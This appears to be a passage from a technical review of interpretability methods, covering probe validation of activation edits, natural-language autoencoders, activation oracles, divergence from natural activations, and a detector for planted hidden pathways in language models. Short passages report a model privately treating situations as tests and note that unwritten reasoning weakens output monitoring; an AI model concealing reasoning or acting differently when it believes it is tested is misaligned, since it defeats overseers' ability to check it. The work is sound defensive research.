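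An extra experiment by Khorasani and colleagues fits this explanation. When they raised the target verb's logit without lowering the original verb's, completeness on Llama fell from 0.94 to 0.74, while selectivity stayed at 0.81. The probe's output appears to depend at least partly on which of the two verbs has the higher logit. To separate the subject's number from the predicted verb, a researcher could train and test the validation probe on sentences where number doesn't determine the next word, such as "The keys near the cabinet will".

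Khorasani and colleagues also used the CausalGym benchmark of linguistic tasks. To measure selectivity, they checked whether a probe could still identify which kind of preposition appeared in the last twelve tokens. On the pronoun task, all four methods scored a perfect 1.0 in both models. But their example prompt for gender, "John walked because", contains no preposition. If the other prompts for this task don't either, the probe has only one answer to learn, and its perfect scores don't measure damage. A property can test selectivity only if it varies between prompts and the probe can detect that variation.

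These experiments show that probe-guided edits can fail a second probe, but they don't show how often edits pass the second probe without changing what the model uses. Khorasani and colleagues judged the edits only by validation probes, not by the models' answers. The BERT results include answers, but BERT is a much older model and the results cover only its last layer.

### Where to put the probe

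In both studies, the validation probe classified the edited activation before any later layer had processed it. This can show whether the edit resembles a natural change in number and whether it disturbed other properties at that site, but not whether the change survives in later layers. To test that, a researcher also has to train validation probes at later layers, each on natural activations from its own layer.

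A later probe at the same token position can still respond to the edit for a trivial reason. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the edit stays in the sum unless some layer counteracts it. Let *x* be the later activation in the unedited run, *x̂* the activation at the same place in the edited run, and *e* the original edit. If the layers in between ignored the edit, the later activation would be *x* + *e*. The researcher can therefore compare three scores from a linear probe with weights *w* and constant *b*:

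- *w·x* + *b*, without the edit
- *w·*(*x* + *e*) + *b*, if the edit were simply carried forward
- *w·x̂* + *b*, in the edited run

Suppose the first two scores are −3 and +2. If the edited run gives +5, the layers in between have strengthened the change towards plural. If it gives −2, they have removed most of that change, much as GPT-2's layers flatten small changes and produce activation plateaus. A score of +2 suggests that they left its size unchanged along the probe's direction.

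A probe at another position avoids the problem of simple copying. An edit at "key" can affect the final position only if attention carries something there. Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced this step to layer 13 in Gemma 2B, so we expect an early edit at the subject to change a probe's score at the final position little before that layer and much more after it. If the verb changed but the probe's score did not, the edit may have worked in some other way, or the probe may poorly classify activations from edited runs.

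Patches with known effects can help tell these explanations apart. Patching the whole activation for "keys" into the run on "key" should move the later probes' predictions towards plural. Patching in the activation for "lock", another singular noun, should leave them roughly unchanged. If the probes get these cases wrong, their scores on a new edit deserve little trust. Canby and colleagues' formulas work at any layer, so a study could easily report completeness and selectivity at the edit and at several points after it. Even then, the scores would show only that information about number reached a later activation, not that the model used it.

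### Translating activations into text

A probe can only detect a change in the property it was built for. Tools that translate activations into text could reveal side effects that nobody thought to test for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards close reconstructions.

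This training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training progressed in all three Claude models they tested. They also used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test when its output didn't mention one, and they supported these findings with other methods.

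To check an edit *e*, a researcher could generate descriptions of the activation before and after it (*h* and *h* + *e*), and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to list the differences. If *g* turns an activation into text and back, the researcher can also compare the difference between the two reconstructions, *g*(*h* + *e*) − *g*(*h*), with *e*. If that difference and *e* point in very different directions, the descriptions leave out most of what the edit did. This could easily happen with small edits, because the error in each reconstruction may be larger than the edit.

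The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that lists individual words instead of sentences. It uses a model's average sensitivities to convert an intermediate activation into the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy sensitivities to this average. Their improved version groups similar activations, learns to give little weight to groups that produce poor results, and filters out spurious words. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

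The improved lens is still a single linear map at each layer, so at the edited site it has the same weakness as a linear probe. If a researcher adds a steering vector for plurals and the lens then lists plural words at that site, this confirms what the vector contains but not that it had any effect.

The reliability of such tools also matters for monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that more capable models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

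*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) describes one way a tool that turns activations into text can fail. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned versions of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with one of five secret words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Some versions gave clues without mentioning the word, and others learned to refuse when asked for it. They then inserted activations from these models into oracles and asked the oracles for the secret word.

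Oracles did worst on the model that supplied their training activations. For the models that gave clues and had trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word. Training on any of the fine-tuned models therefore made oracles less accurate, especially at naming the word that had been present throughout training. All the oracles did worse on models that had learned to refuse, and the differences between them were smaller.

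Missing information in the activations can't explain these failures, because the original oracle could usually name the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations, and these identified the secret word far more often than chance even when the oracle didn't name it. The probes might have learned to recognise each fine-tuned model instead of its word, and the researchers acknowledge this problem for similar probes on the original activations. They got better evidence by removing the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, which made the probability of the secret word go up again. The oracle must therefore still have had access to the word, but its training had made it less likely to report it.

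The study covers only five words and one base model, but the same problem could affect checks on interventions. If someone trained an oracle only on activations from a model steered towards plurals, every example would contain the plural edit, and the oracle might learn not to mention it. It would be safer to train the oracle on ordinary activations and then measure how often it detects patches with known effects.

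That detection rate determines how strongly a negative result suggests that the property didn't change. Suppose an edit had a 50% chance of changing the intended property, and the oracle never reports a change that didn't happen. If the oracle detects 94% of real changes and reports no change, the probability that the property changed falls to about 6%. If it detects only 35% of them, the probability is still about 39%.

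## Whether the altered activation is one the model could produce

A validation probe is trained on natural activations, so its score on an edited activation is reliable only if that activation resembles natural ones. The model's later layers have the same limitation, because training adjusted them to the activations that earlier layers produce. Grant and colleagues studied how often interventions move activations outside the natural distribution, which they call divergence, and when this undermines the conclusions drawn from an intervention.

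### Mixing two natural activations

A patch can create an unnatural activation even if every number in it comes from a natural one. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc with centre *c* and radius *r*. The source activation is *c* + (*u*₁, *u*₂), the target is *c* + (*v*₁, *v*₂), and both are in the disc. If a researcher copies the first coordinate from the source and keeps the second from the target, the result is *c* + (*u*₁, *v*₂), which is outside the disc whenever

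*u*₁² + *v*₂² > *r*²

If the source is at (*r*, 0) and the target is at (0, *r*) relative to the centre, both are on the edge, and the mixture is at (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre.

Most mixtures are less extreme. If the source and target are random points in an evenly filled disc, the mixture falls outside the disc about 9% of the time. But if the natural activations lie only on the edge, as they would if the weekdays formed an ideal ring, almost every mixture misses the ring.

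Grant and colleagues prove that patching is always safe only if the natural set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. Among convex sets (those that contain the straight line between any two of their points), only boxes aligned with the axes meet this condition. Suppose one coordinate encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, and another encoded the same for the predicted verb. Natural activations would rarely combine a plural subject with a singular verb, but patching one coordinate would create that combination. The same problem affects DAS, which mixes coordinates after a rotation. The theorem shows that some pairs of activations give an unnatural mixture, but not how common such pairs are or how far their mixtures lie from the natural set.

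### Divergence in three common methods

To find out what happens in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods:

- Mean-difference patching, which is additive steering with a difference of averages. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. They compared 2,000 reconstructions from layer 25 of the same model with the originals.
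- Boundless DAS, which they applied to a 7-billion-parameter model on a task about prices, with 1,000 edited activations.

They matched each edited activation with the natural one it was meant to approximate, and compared the edited and natural sets by the earth mover's distance. For two sets of *N* activations, this is

EMD = min (1/*N*) Σ ‖*hᵢ* − *ĥ*₍π₍ᵢ₎₎‖

where the minimum is over every way π of pairing the natural activations *hᵢ* with the edited ones. It is the smallest average distance that would turn one set into the other. Two samples of natural activations are also some distance apart, so the researchers used a comparison between natural sets as a baseline.

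All three methods exceeded the baseline. This shows that divergence is common, although some was inevitable for sparse autoencoders because their reconstructions are never exact. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence doesn't make the methods invalid, since a model may respond to an unnatural activation just as it would to a natural one.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix *W* whose rows are (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding *v* = (1, 1) to an activation doesn't change the result of multiplying it by *W*, because *Wv* = 0. For example, *W* maps both (3, 1) and (4, 2) to (2, 4).

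But the calculation inside the matrix product does change. The first weight multiplies 3 in one case and 4 in the other, and the two changes in each row cancel. The divergence is therefore harmless to a claim about the output of *W* but not to a claim about what its individual weights contribute. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation ψ and any set *X* of activations. A change *v* is harmless to the result of ψ if

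ψ(*x* + *v*) = ψ(*x*) for every *x* in *X*

If ψ covers all the remaining layers, *v* may still change the activations in some of them before its effect disappears, so it may not be harmless to a claim about one of those layers.

Divergence can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. The output may then confirm the researcher's hypothesis for the wrong reason.

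### A worked example

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which anyone can check this by hand. It has four inputs, *h*₁ to *h*₄, and three hidden units. Each unit uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] for class A and [0, 0, 1, 0.5] for class B. Subtracting the class B average from the class A average gives the vector that should turn B into A, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5].

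| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1: [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2: [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1: [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1: [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2: [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

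Both edits change the answer to A. In case 1 the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural activations. In case 2 it comes from unit 1, which is also active in a natural class-A activation. Someone who saw only the scores would find nothing wrong with either edit, since natural class-A activations also score 0.5 and 0.25.

Case 2 isn't entirely natural either. Unit 1 fires only because it receives 0.25 from *h*₄, which is zero in every natural member of class A. The unit is part of the network's normal route to A, but here an unusual combination of inputs activates it.

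Grant and colleagues suggest checking whether divergence is responsible by moving the edited activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of the class's natural activations. Class A has two members here, so the hull is the line segment between them. Both edited activations move to its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], where the score is 0, so neither counts as A any more. The researchers take this to confirm that the original effect came from an unnatural activation. However, the midpoint is the only point on the segment with a score of 0, and it is not itself a natural activation. The test would be more convincing if it used a point close to natural members of the class.

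Whether the hidden pathway matters depends on the claim. In their talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a" pathway that does something and claiming to have found "the" pathway that does it. The first edit supports the weaker claim, because unit 3 can make this network answer A, but it is no evidence that unit 3 is how the network recognises class A.

### A change that appears only in another context

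An edit can also have an effect that stays dormant until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number *z* that comes from the context. The network now chooses the highest of three scores:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + *z* − 1

After the first edit, unit 3 is 0.5, so A scores 0.25 and C scores *z* − 0.5. A ties with B and wins because it comes first. The edit seems to work if the researcher tests it only with *z* = 0, but the network answers C once *z* passes 0.75. Unit 3 is zero on natural activations, so C can win there only if *z* is above 1.25. At *z* = 1, the network classifies all the natural activations as A or B but the edited one as C.

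Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend trying a range of them and reporting any units that fire only after the edit.

But checking for newly active units would miss another of their examples. Suppose the sign of

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

decides the answer, and *h*₁ always equals *h*₂ on natural inputs. The first two terms cancel, so only *h*₃ and *h*₄ affect the natural decision. The target activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives *y* = 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. If a researcher copies only *h*₂ from the source, the activation becomes (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* becomes −1. The patch has produced the source's answer without touching either of the entries that normally determine it. Every value in the edited activation occurs naturally, and only the combination is new. The researchers consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

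### How to measure the distance

A researcher who wants to know how unnatural an edited activation is can choose from several distances, each of which assumes something about the shape of the natural distribution. The nearest-neighbour distance is the distance to the closest recorded natural activation. Mahalanobis distance instead uses the average μ and covariance matrix Σ of the natural activations:

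*d*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ))

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to changes in directions where natural activations vary less. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) prefer it to Euclidean distance for this reason in *In-Distribution Steering*.

Local PCA distance assumes natural activations that are near each other lie close to a flat surface. Grant and colleagues run PCA on the neighbours of a natural activation, keep enough directions to explain 95% of the variance, and measure how far the edited activation is from the resulting flat surface. They say they use the surface at the natural activation nearest to the edited one, but their formula takes the smallest distance to any of the surfaces.

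The ring of weekdays shows how much these choices matter. Suppose natural activations are spread evenly and densely around a circle of radius 1. One edited activation is halfway along the straight line from Tuesday to Friday, 0.22 from the centre, and another is 2 from the centre.

| Distance | On the ring | Halfway along the line | Twice the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.78 | 1 |
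| Mahalanobis | 1.41 | 0.31 | 2.83 |
| Local PCA, nearest surface | 0 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Local PCA, any surface | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

Mahalanobis distance makes the halfway point look more typical than any natural activation, because it measures distance from the mean, which lies in the empty middle of the ring. It suits a single cloud of activations without holes. Local PCA gives the far point a distance of 0 if any local surface may be used, because the tangents to the ring at two other places pass through that point.

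The nearest-neighbour distance works here only because the sample is dense. If the researcher had recorded just the seven daily averages, the halfway point would be closer to one of them than neighbouring days are to each other. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so even a large sample leaves wide gaps. For the same reason, researchers often reduce the number of dimensions before they calculate Mahalanobis distance. Liu and Chen keep 200 principal components and add a term for whatever lies outside them, because the distance would otherwise miss edits in the discarded directions. In 200 dimensions, natural activations typically have a Mahalanobis distance of about 14 from the average, so researchers have to base the threshold on the distances of natural activations instead of a rule such as two standard deviations.

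The earth mover's distance assumes no particular shape for the distribution of activations, but it evaluates a set of edits as a whole. If half of the edits were meant to produce plurals and half singulars, but every edit produced a natural activation of the other kind, the distance could still be close to zero. It could also stay low if a few edits among thousands produced activations far from any natural one.

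A paper can easily report how its edits compare with natural variation in activations, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) does for the model Gemma 3 across 3,000 trials. The edited activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, and their lengths differed by at most 10%. The paper concludes that the edits stayed well within the natural range. The lengths support this, but 95% of natural pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.997, so a value just over 0.99 would be unusual. The paper's better evidence is that edits at different token positions moved activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position had the expected effect, which general disruption would not explain.

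None of these distances accounts for what later layers do with the edit, and Liu and Chen found that nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances poorly predicted whether an edit worked by the wrong mechanism. Grant and colleagues propose a test that involves later layers. It isolates the part of an edit that local PCA cannot account for, adds that part to many natural activations, and classifies it as harmful if any output changes by more than a set amount. They warn that the test can miss dormant changes because it covers only the activations chosen for it.

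The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a simpler rule for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmless if their effect is small and pernicious if it is large. But researchers usually want a patch to have a large effect. If the rule flagged both edits in the ReLU network, it would give them the same label, although only one depends on a silent unit. Such a label is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a conclusion.

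### Training an edit to resemble natural activations

Researchers can also try to prevent divergence. DAS rewards an edit for producing the right answer, and Grant and colleagues add a reward for producing the right activation, which they call the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) introduced this loss for comparing two networks when researchers cannot intervene on one of them, as may be the case with a brain.

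Suppose a patch should make "key" plural and leave everything else alone. The researcher looks for natural activations that already have this combination of values and averages them to get a target, *h*_CL. For an edited activation *ĥ*, the loss is

*L*_CL = ½‖*ĥ* − *h*_CL‖² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *h*_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target. Training minimises *εL*_CL + *L*_DAS, where *ε* sets the weight of resemblance relative to the answer.

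In the Boundless DAS experiment on prices, a small *ε* reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. Because prices vary continuously, few activations in the existing data had exactly the right values, so the researchers had to generate a matching prompt for each edit.

They then tested a modified loss that applies only to the subspaces for the variables in the hypothesis. The data were artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, divided into ten classes. Training on behaviour alone gave a distance of 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions, and training on the CL loss alone gave 0.007. Accuracy on data that included held-out classes was 99.7% and 99.9%, respectively. So training on the CL loss found a suitable subspace without using the network's answers, though it required the correct values for each activation. Part of the difference in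 distance probably comes from selection, because the researchers kept the most accurate version of the first alignment but the lowest-distance version of the second.

Lower divergence was also associated with better generalisation. When the researchers trained an alignment on four closely spaced classes and tested it on four widely spaced ones, or the reverse, the CL loss did better than the behavioural loss. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes was 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in distance (*R*² = 0.73). The runs used different losses, which could have affected accuracy in other ways, so this is only modest evidence that divergence itself reduces accuracy.

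An average can also be a poor target. In the ReLU network, the average of class A is the midpoint that scores 0, so an edit that matched it would fail to produce A. The loss works best when the hypothesis distinguishes all the variables that matter, because each average then covers only similar activations. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested the modified loss only in simple settings, and that it reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence.

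### Limiting or correcting an edit

Steering poses a related problem because the researcher chooses the strength. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of opposite answers to the same question to measure the model's preference between them and its utility, which they based on the total probability of giving either one. Stronger steering increased preference until it levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and then declined. They attribute the decline to activations leaving the region that later layers can handle. Their formula fits the curves well, but any damage that grows with the size of an edit could produce similar curves, so a researcher would still need to measure the activations to check whether they left that region.

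Vogels and colleagues limit the steering strength α using the model's own activations. They record activations on prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour, reduce them with PCA, and find the Mahalanobis distance that 95% of them fall within. At each token, the method adds the steering vector *v* to the activation *h*, using the largest α that keeps *h* + α*v* within that distance. Across seven datasets, it had the highest average steering score for five of six models. If no strength brings the activation within the limit, the method uses the one that comes closest, so some edited activations still fall outside it. The distance also doesn't account for any part of the steering vector that PCA discards.

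Another approach is to make the edit first and then correct it using a general model of natural activations. Such a model could correct any edit, whereas the curved paths of Wurgaft and colleagues and Oozeer and colleagues require a set of related concepts such as weekdays. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on one billion activations from Llama models. It is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps.

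To correct a steered activation *a*, they first rescale it and mix it with random noise *n*:

*z* = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tn*

With *t* = 0.5, half of the mixture is noise, which the diffusion model then removes in 20 steps. Ideally, this replaces the unnatural details and keeps the intended concept. A larger *t* allows more correction but preserves less of the edit.

Luo and colleagues checked the generative model by producing 50,000 activations from pure noise and measuring their Fréchet distance from real ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 6.91 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder and 2.60 between two sets of real activations. The Fréchet distance depends only on the means and covariances of the two sets, so a small distance does not guarantee that the generated activations are distributed like real ones. A ring and a filled disc, for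 example, can have the same mean and covariance.

In steering experiments, another language model rated the text as more fluent with the denoising correction than without it, at the same strength of the target concept. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation. However, more fluent text doesn't show that the intended edit survived. The correction might have weakened an unwanted side effect, or it might have replaced the edit with a different route to the same concept. Applying a validation probe before and after the correction would help distinguish these two cases.

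The diffusion model also treats every token position separately, so it cannot correct the mismatch between a patched noun and the later words, which still carry information about the original noun.

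## Detecting interventions that succeed by a route the model does not normally use

Grant and colleagues call it pernicious divergence when an intervention succeeds through a hidden pathway. In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions do this, so researchers cannot check a detector's results against known answers.

Liu and Chen created a ground truth by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They could then switch off the pathways and see which interventions stopped working.

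### Planting a pathway

The interventions covered verb agreement, with prompts like "The keys near the cabinet", and pronoun gender, with prompts like "The king from Paris said that", where the next word should be "he". Liu and Chen edited the activation at the subject or at the final token, and planted the pathways two or four layers later.

A planted unit takes the vector *x* that enters the MLP at its layer, at the final position, and computes

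*a*(*x*) = ReLU(*u·x* − *b*)

where *u* is a direction of length 1. The threshold *b* is the largest value of *u·x* on any benchmark prompt, plus a margin of between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations. The unit is therefore exactly zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model answers them as before. Other text might still activate it.

Suppose *u·x* never exceeds 2 on the benchmark prompts, its standard deviation is 0.5, and the threshold *b* is 2.2. An edit that raises *u·x* to 2.7 gives the unit a value of 0.5, which is one standard deviation past the threshold. Liu and Chen scaled most of the pathways so that an overshoot of this size changes the logit difference by about 3.

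Each modified model had 24 planted units. Half used directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an edit could activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half used directions in which natural activations hardly vary, much like the dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' construction. Liu and Chen built four families of pathway, which differ in how they affect the output:

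- Silent pathways are new units that write directly to the residual stream.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 such neurons.
- In-range pathways spread a stronger drive over 128 neurons, but stop each neuron at the edge of its natural range.

Silent, hijack and distributed pathways push individual neurons outside their natural range. An in-range pathway leaves every neuron within its natural range, and only the combination of their values is unnatural.

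Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and again with them off. If the intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. They also labelled an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference. For example, if the difference is +4 with the pathways on and +1.5 with them off, the pathways supply 2.5 of the 4, so the intervention is pathway-dominated. The model would still give the intended answer with the pathways off, so the intervention is not a wrong-mechanism success.

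The labels cover only the planted pathways. If a model already had a hidden pathway of its own, a success that relied on it would count as genuine.

### Distance at the edited site

Liu and Chen tested about 1.4 million interventions, including whole-activation patches, mean-difference steering at up to five times its usual strength, and several versions of DAS. They evaluated each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a random genuine success, so guessing gives 0.5.

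On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 across the four models, so successes that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On verb agreement, the AUROCs ranged from 0.20 to 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit can reverse the answer through a planted pathway, while reversing it through the model's own computation often takes a larger edit.

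The distances do better when the comparison includes failed interventions. Local PCA then had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 for finding pathway-dominated interventions in the silent, hijack and distributed families. But researchers mostly draw conclusions from interventions that worked, and for those the distance at the site helped little.

Grant and colleagues' test adds the unnatural part of an edit to natural activations. Its results were inconsistent, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87 among successful edits. Measuring distance in the later layers worked better, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.94 for the silent, hijack and distributed families, but an activation in those layers can be unusual without affecting the answer.

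### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), tests whether the answer depends on the unusual activity. It needs natural prompts but no labels for the interventions:

1. Run the natural prompts and group them by answer. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final position, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Apply the intervention and record the logit difference, LD, and the answer it favours.
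3. Apply the same intervention again, but clamp every later neuron to its natural range for that answer. A neuron above its range goes down to the upper limit, and one below its range goes up to the lower limit. The clamping proceeds layer by layer, so each layer responds to the clamped values before it.
4. Record the new logit difference, LD_c, and calculate

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_c)) / *M*

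where *M* is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. HPC is the margin lost through clamping, as a fraction of a typical natural margin.

Suppose an edit at "key" gives a logit difference of +2 in favour of "are", and one later neuron has a value of 2.5. On natural prompts where the model answers "are", that neuron stays between 0 and 0.5. Each unit of its activity adds 1.5 to the logit difference. Clamping the neuron to 0.5 lowers its value by 2 and the logit difference by 3, to −1, which favours "is". If *M* is 3, HPC is (2 + 1)/3 = 1.

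A high HPC doesn't always mean that clamping would flip the answer. If the edit had produced a difference of +6, clamping would have reduced it to +3, and HPC would still be 1. Conversely, a pathway that moved the difference from −0.2 to +0.3 would have changed the answer, but its HPC would be only about 0.17.

The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions. "Visible" covers the silent, hijack and distributed families, in which single units leave their range.

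| Model and task | Local PCA, all families | HPC, visible | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
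| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The good results on visible pathways are partly due to how the labels were produced. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping the unit to that range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that produced the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible families as a sanity check.

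The averages are also less stable than they look. The AUROCs for visible pathways fell to 0.68–0.77 when Liu and Chen pooled the interventions on GPT-2's gender task instead of averaging over configurations. When they re-ran one configuration on different hardware, HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

On in-range pathways, plain clamping often performed close to chance. The exception was verb agreement in GPT-2, which may be due to how Liu and Chen defined the ranges. They limited the planted drive to each neuron's range over all benchmark prompts, whereas HPC uses the range for one answer. A neuron could therefore have a value that is normal for "is" but out of range for "are", and HPC would detect it.

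The version with projection tests for unnatural combinations. Before clamping a layer, it moves the current activation onto the local PCA surface of the 30 most similar natural activations with the same answer. The projection improved detection considerably in both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but no detector was reliably better than guessing on in-range pathways for Qwen's gender task, where only 6 of the 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

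### How DAS uses planted pathways

On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS in models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, and 81–100% of its successes were pathway-dominated. On verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen.

Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the original models, planted visible pathways in them, and then applied the resulting edits at up to four times their normal strength. On the gender task, between 31% and 77% of the successes were pathway-dominated, even though DAS hadn't been trained on a model with pathways. Moving activations too far in a direction that the model does use can be enough to activate a pathway.

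They then trained a version of DAS that could not use the 32 main directions of natural variation at the site or the direction DAS had found in the original model. It still succeeded on 8–26% of the gender examples with visible pathways, and 76–100% of those successes were pathway-dominated. Someone who saw only the success rate might conclude that the model also stores gender outside its main directions.

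To discourage these shortcuts in GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty to the DAS loss. The penalty measures how far the later MLP activations are from natural activations for the intended answer. On the gender task with visible pathways, it reduced the share of successes that were pathway-dominated from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Grant and colleagues' CL loss instead compares activations at the edited site, where distance was a poor guide in this benchmark.

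The penalty was much less effective for restricted DAS. It lowered the success rate, but 92–100% of the remaining gender successes with visible pathways were still pathway-dominated. The penalty can't redirect the search towards the model's own directions when those directions are unavailable. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only in GPT-2, where unrestricted DAS did not rely on in-range pathways even without it, so the results don't show whether the penalty would prevent DAS from using them. After training with this penalty, distance in the later layers is no longer an independent check.

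### Unmodified models

Testing a detector on planted pathways doesn't show how often such pathways occur in ordinary models, so Liu and Chen also applied HPC to the four original models and measured the share of successful interventions that scored above 1. For whole-activation patches, mean-difference steering and standard DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in every model and task.

Restricted DAS gave a more mixed result. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, when only the leading component and the original DAS direction were excluded. None of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. Liu and Chen think the model's ordinary information probably extends beyond a few directions, so restricted DAS could succeed without a hidden pathway.

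In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on gender scored above 1 under the same restriction. All came from edits at the final token after layer 20 of 28, and these edits pushed neurons that are active on natural inputs beyond their usual range. The edited activations were 2.5 to 7 times as far from the local natural surface as those from whole-activation patches at the same site. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot switch off a pathway they didn't plant.

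To find out what a low count means, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. If 30% of the successes in an ordinary model relied on in-range combinations, a check that catches 2.6% of them would flag about 0.8% of all successes, as high as any rate they observed for standard interventions. The low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that these interventions rarely depend on single neurons outside their range, but very weak evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations.

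HPC also covers only part of the network. It clamps MLP neurons at the final position, and in the two largest models it clamps only every second MLP layer. It does not clamp attention, so an edit that changes which tokens the model attends to could escape detection.

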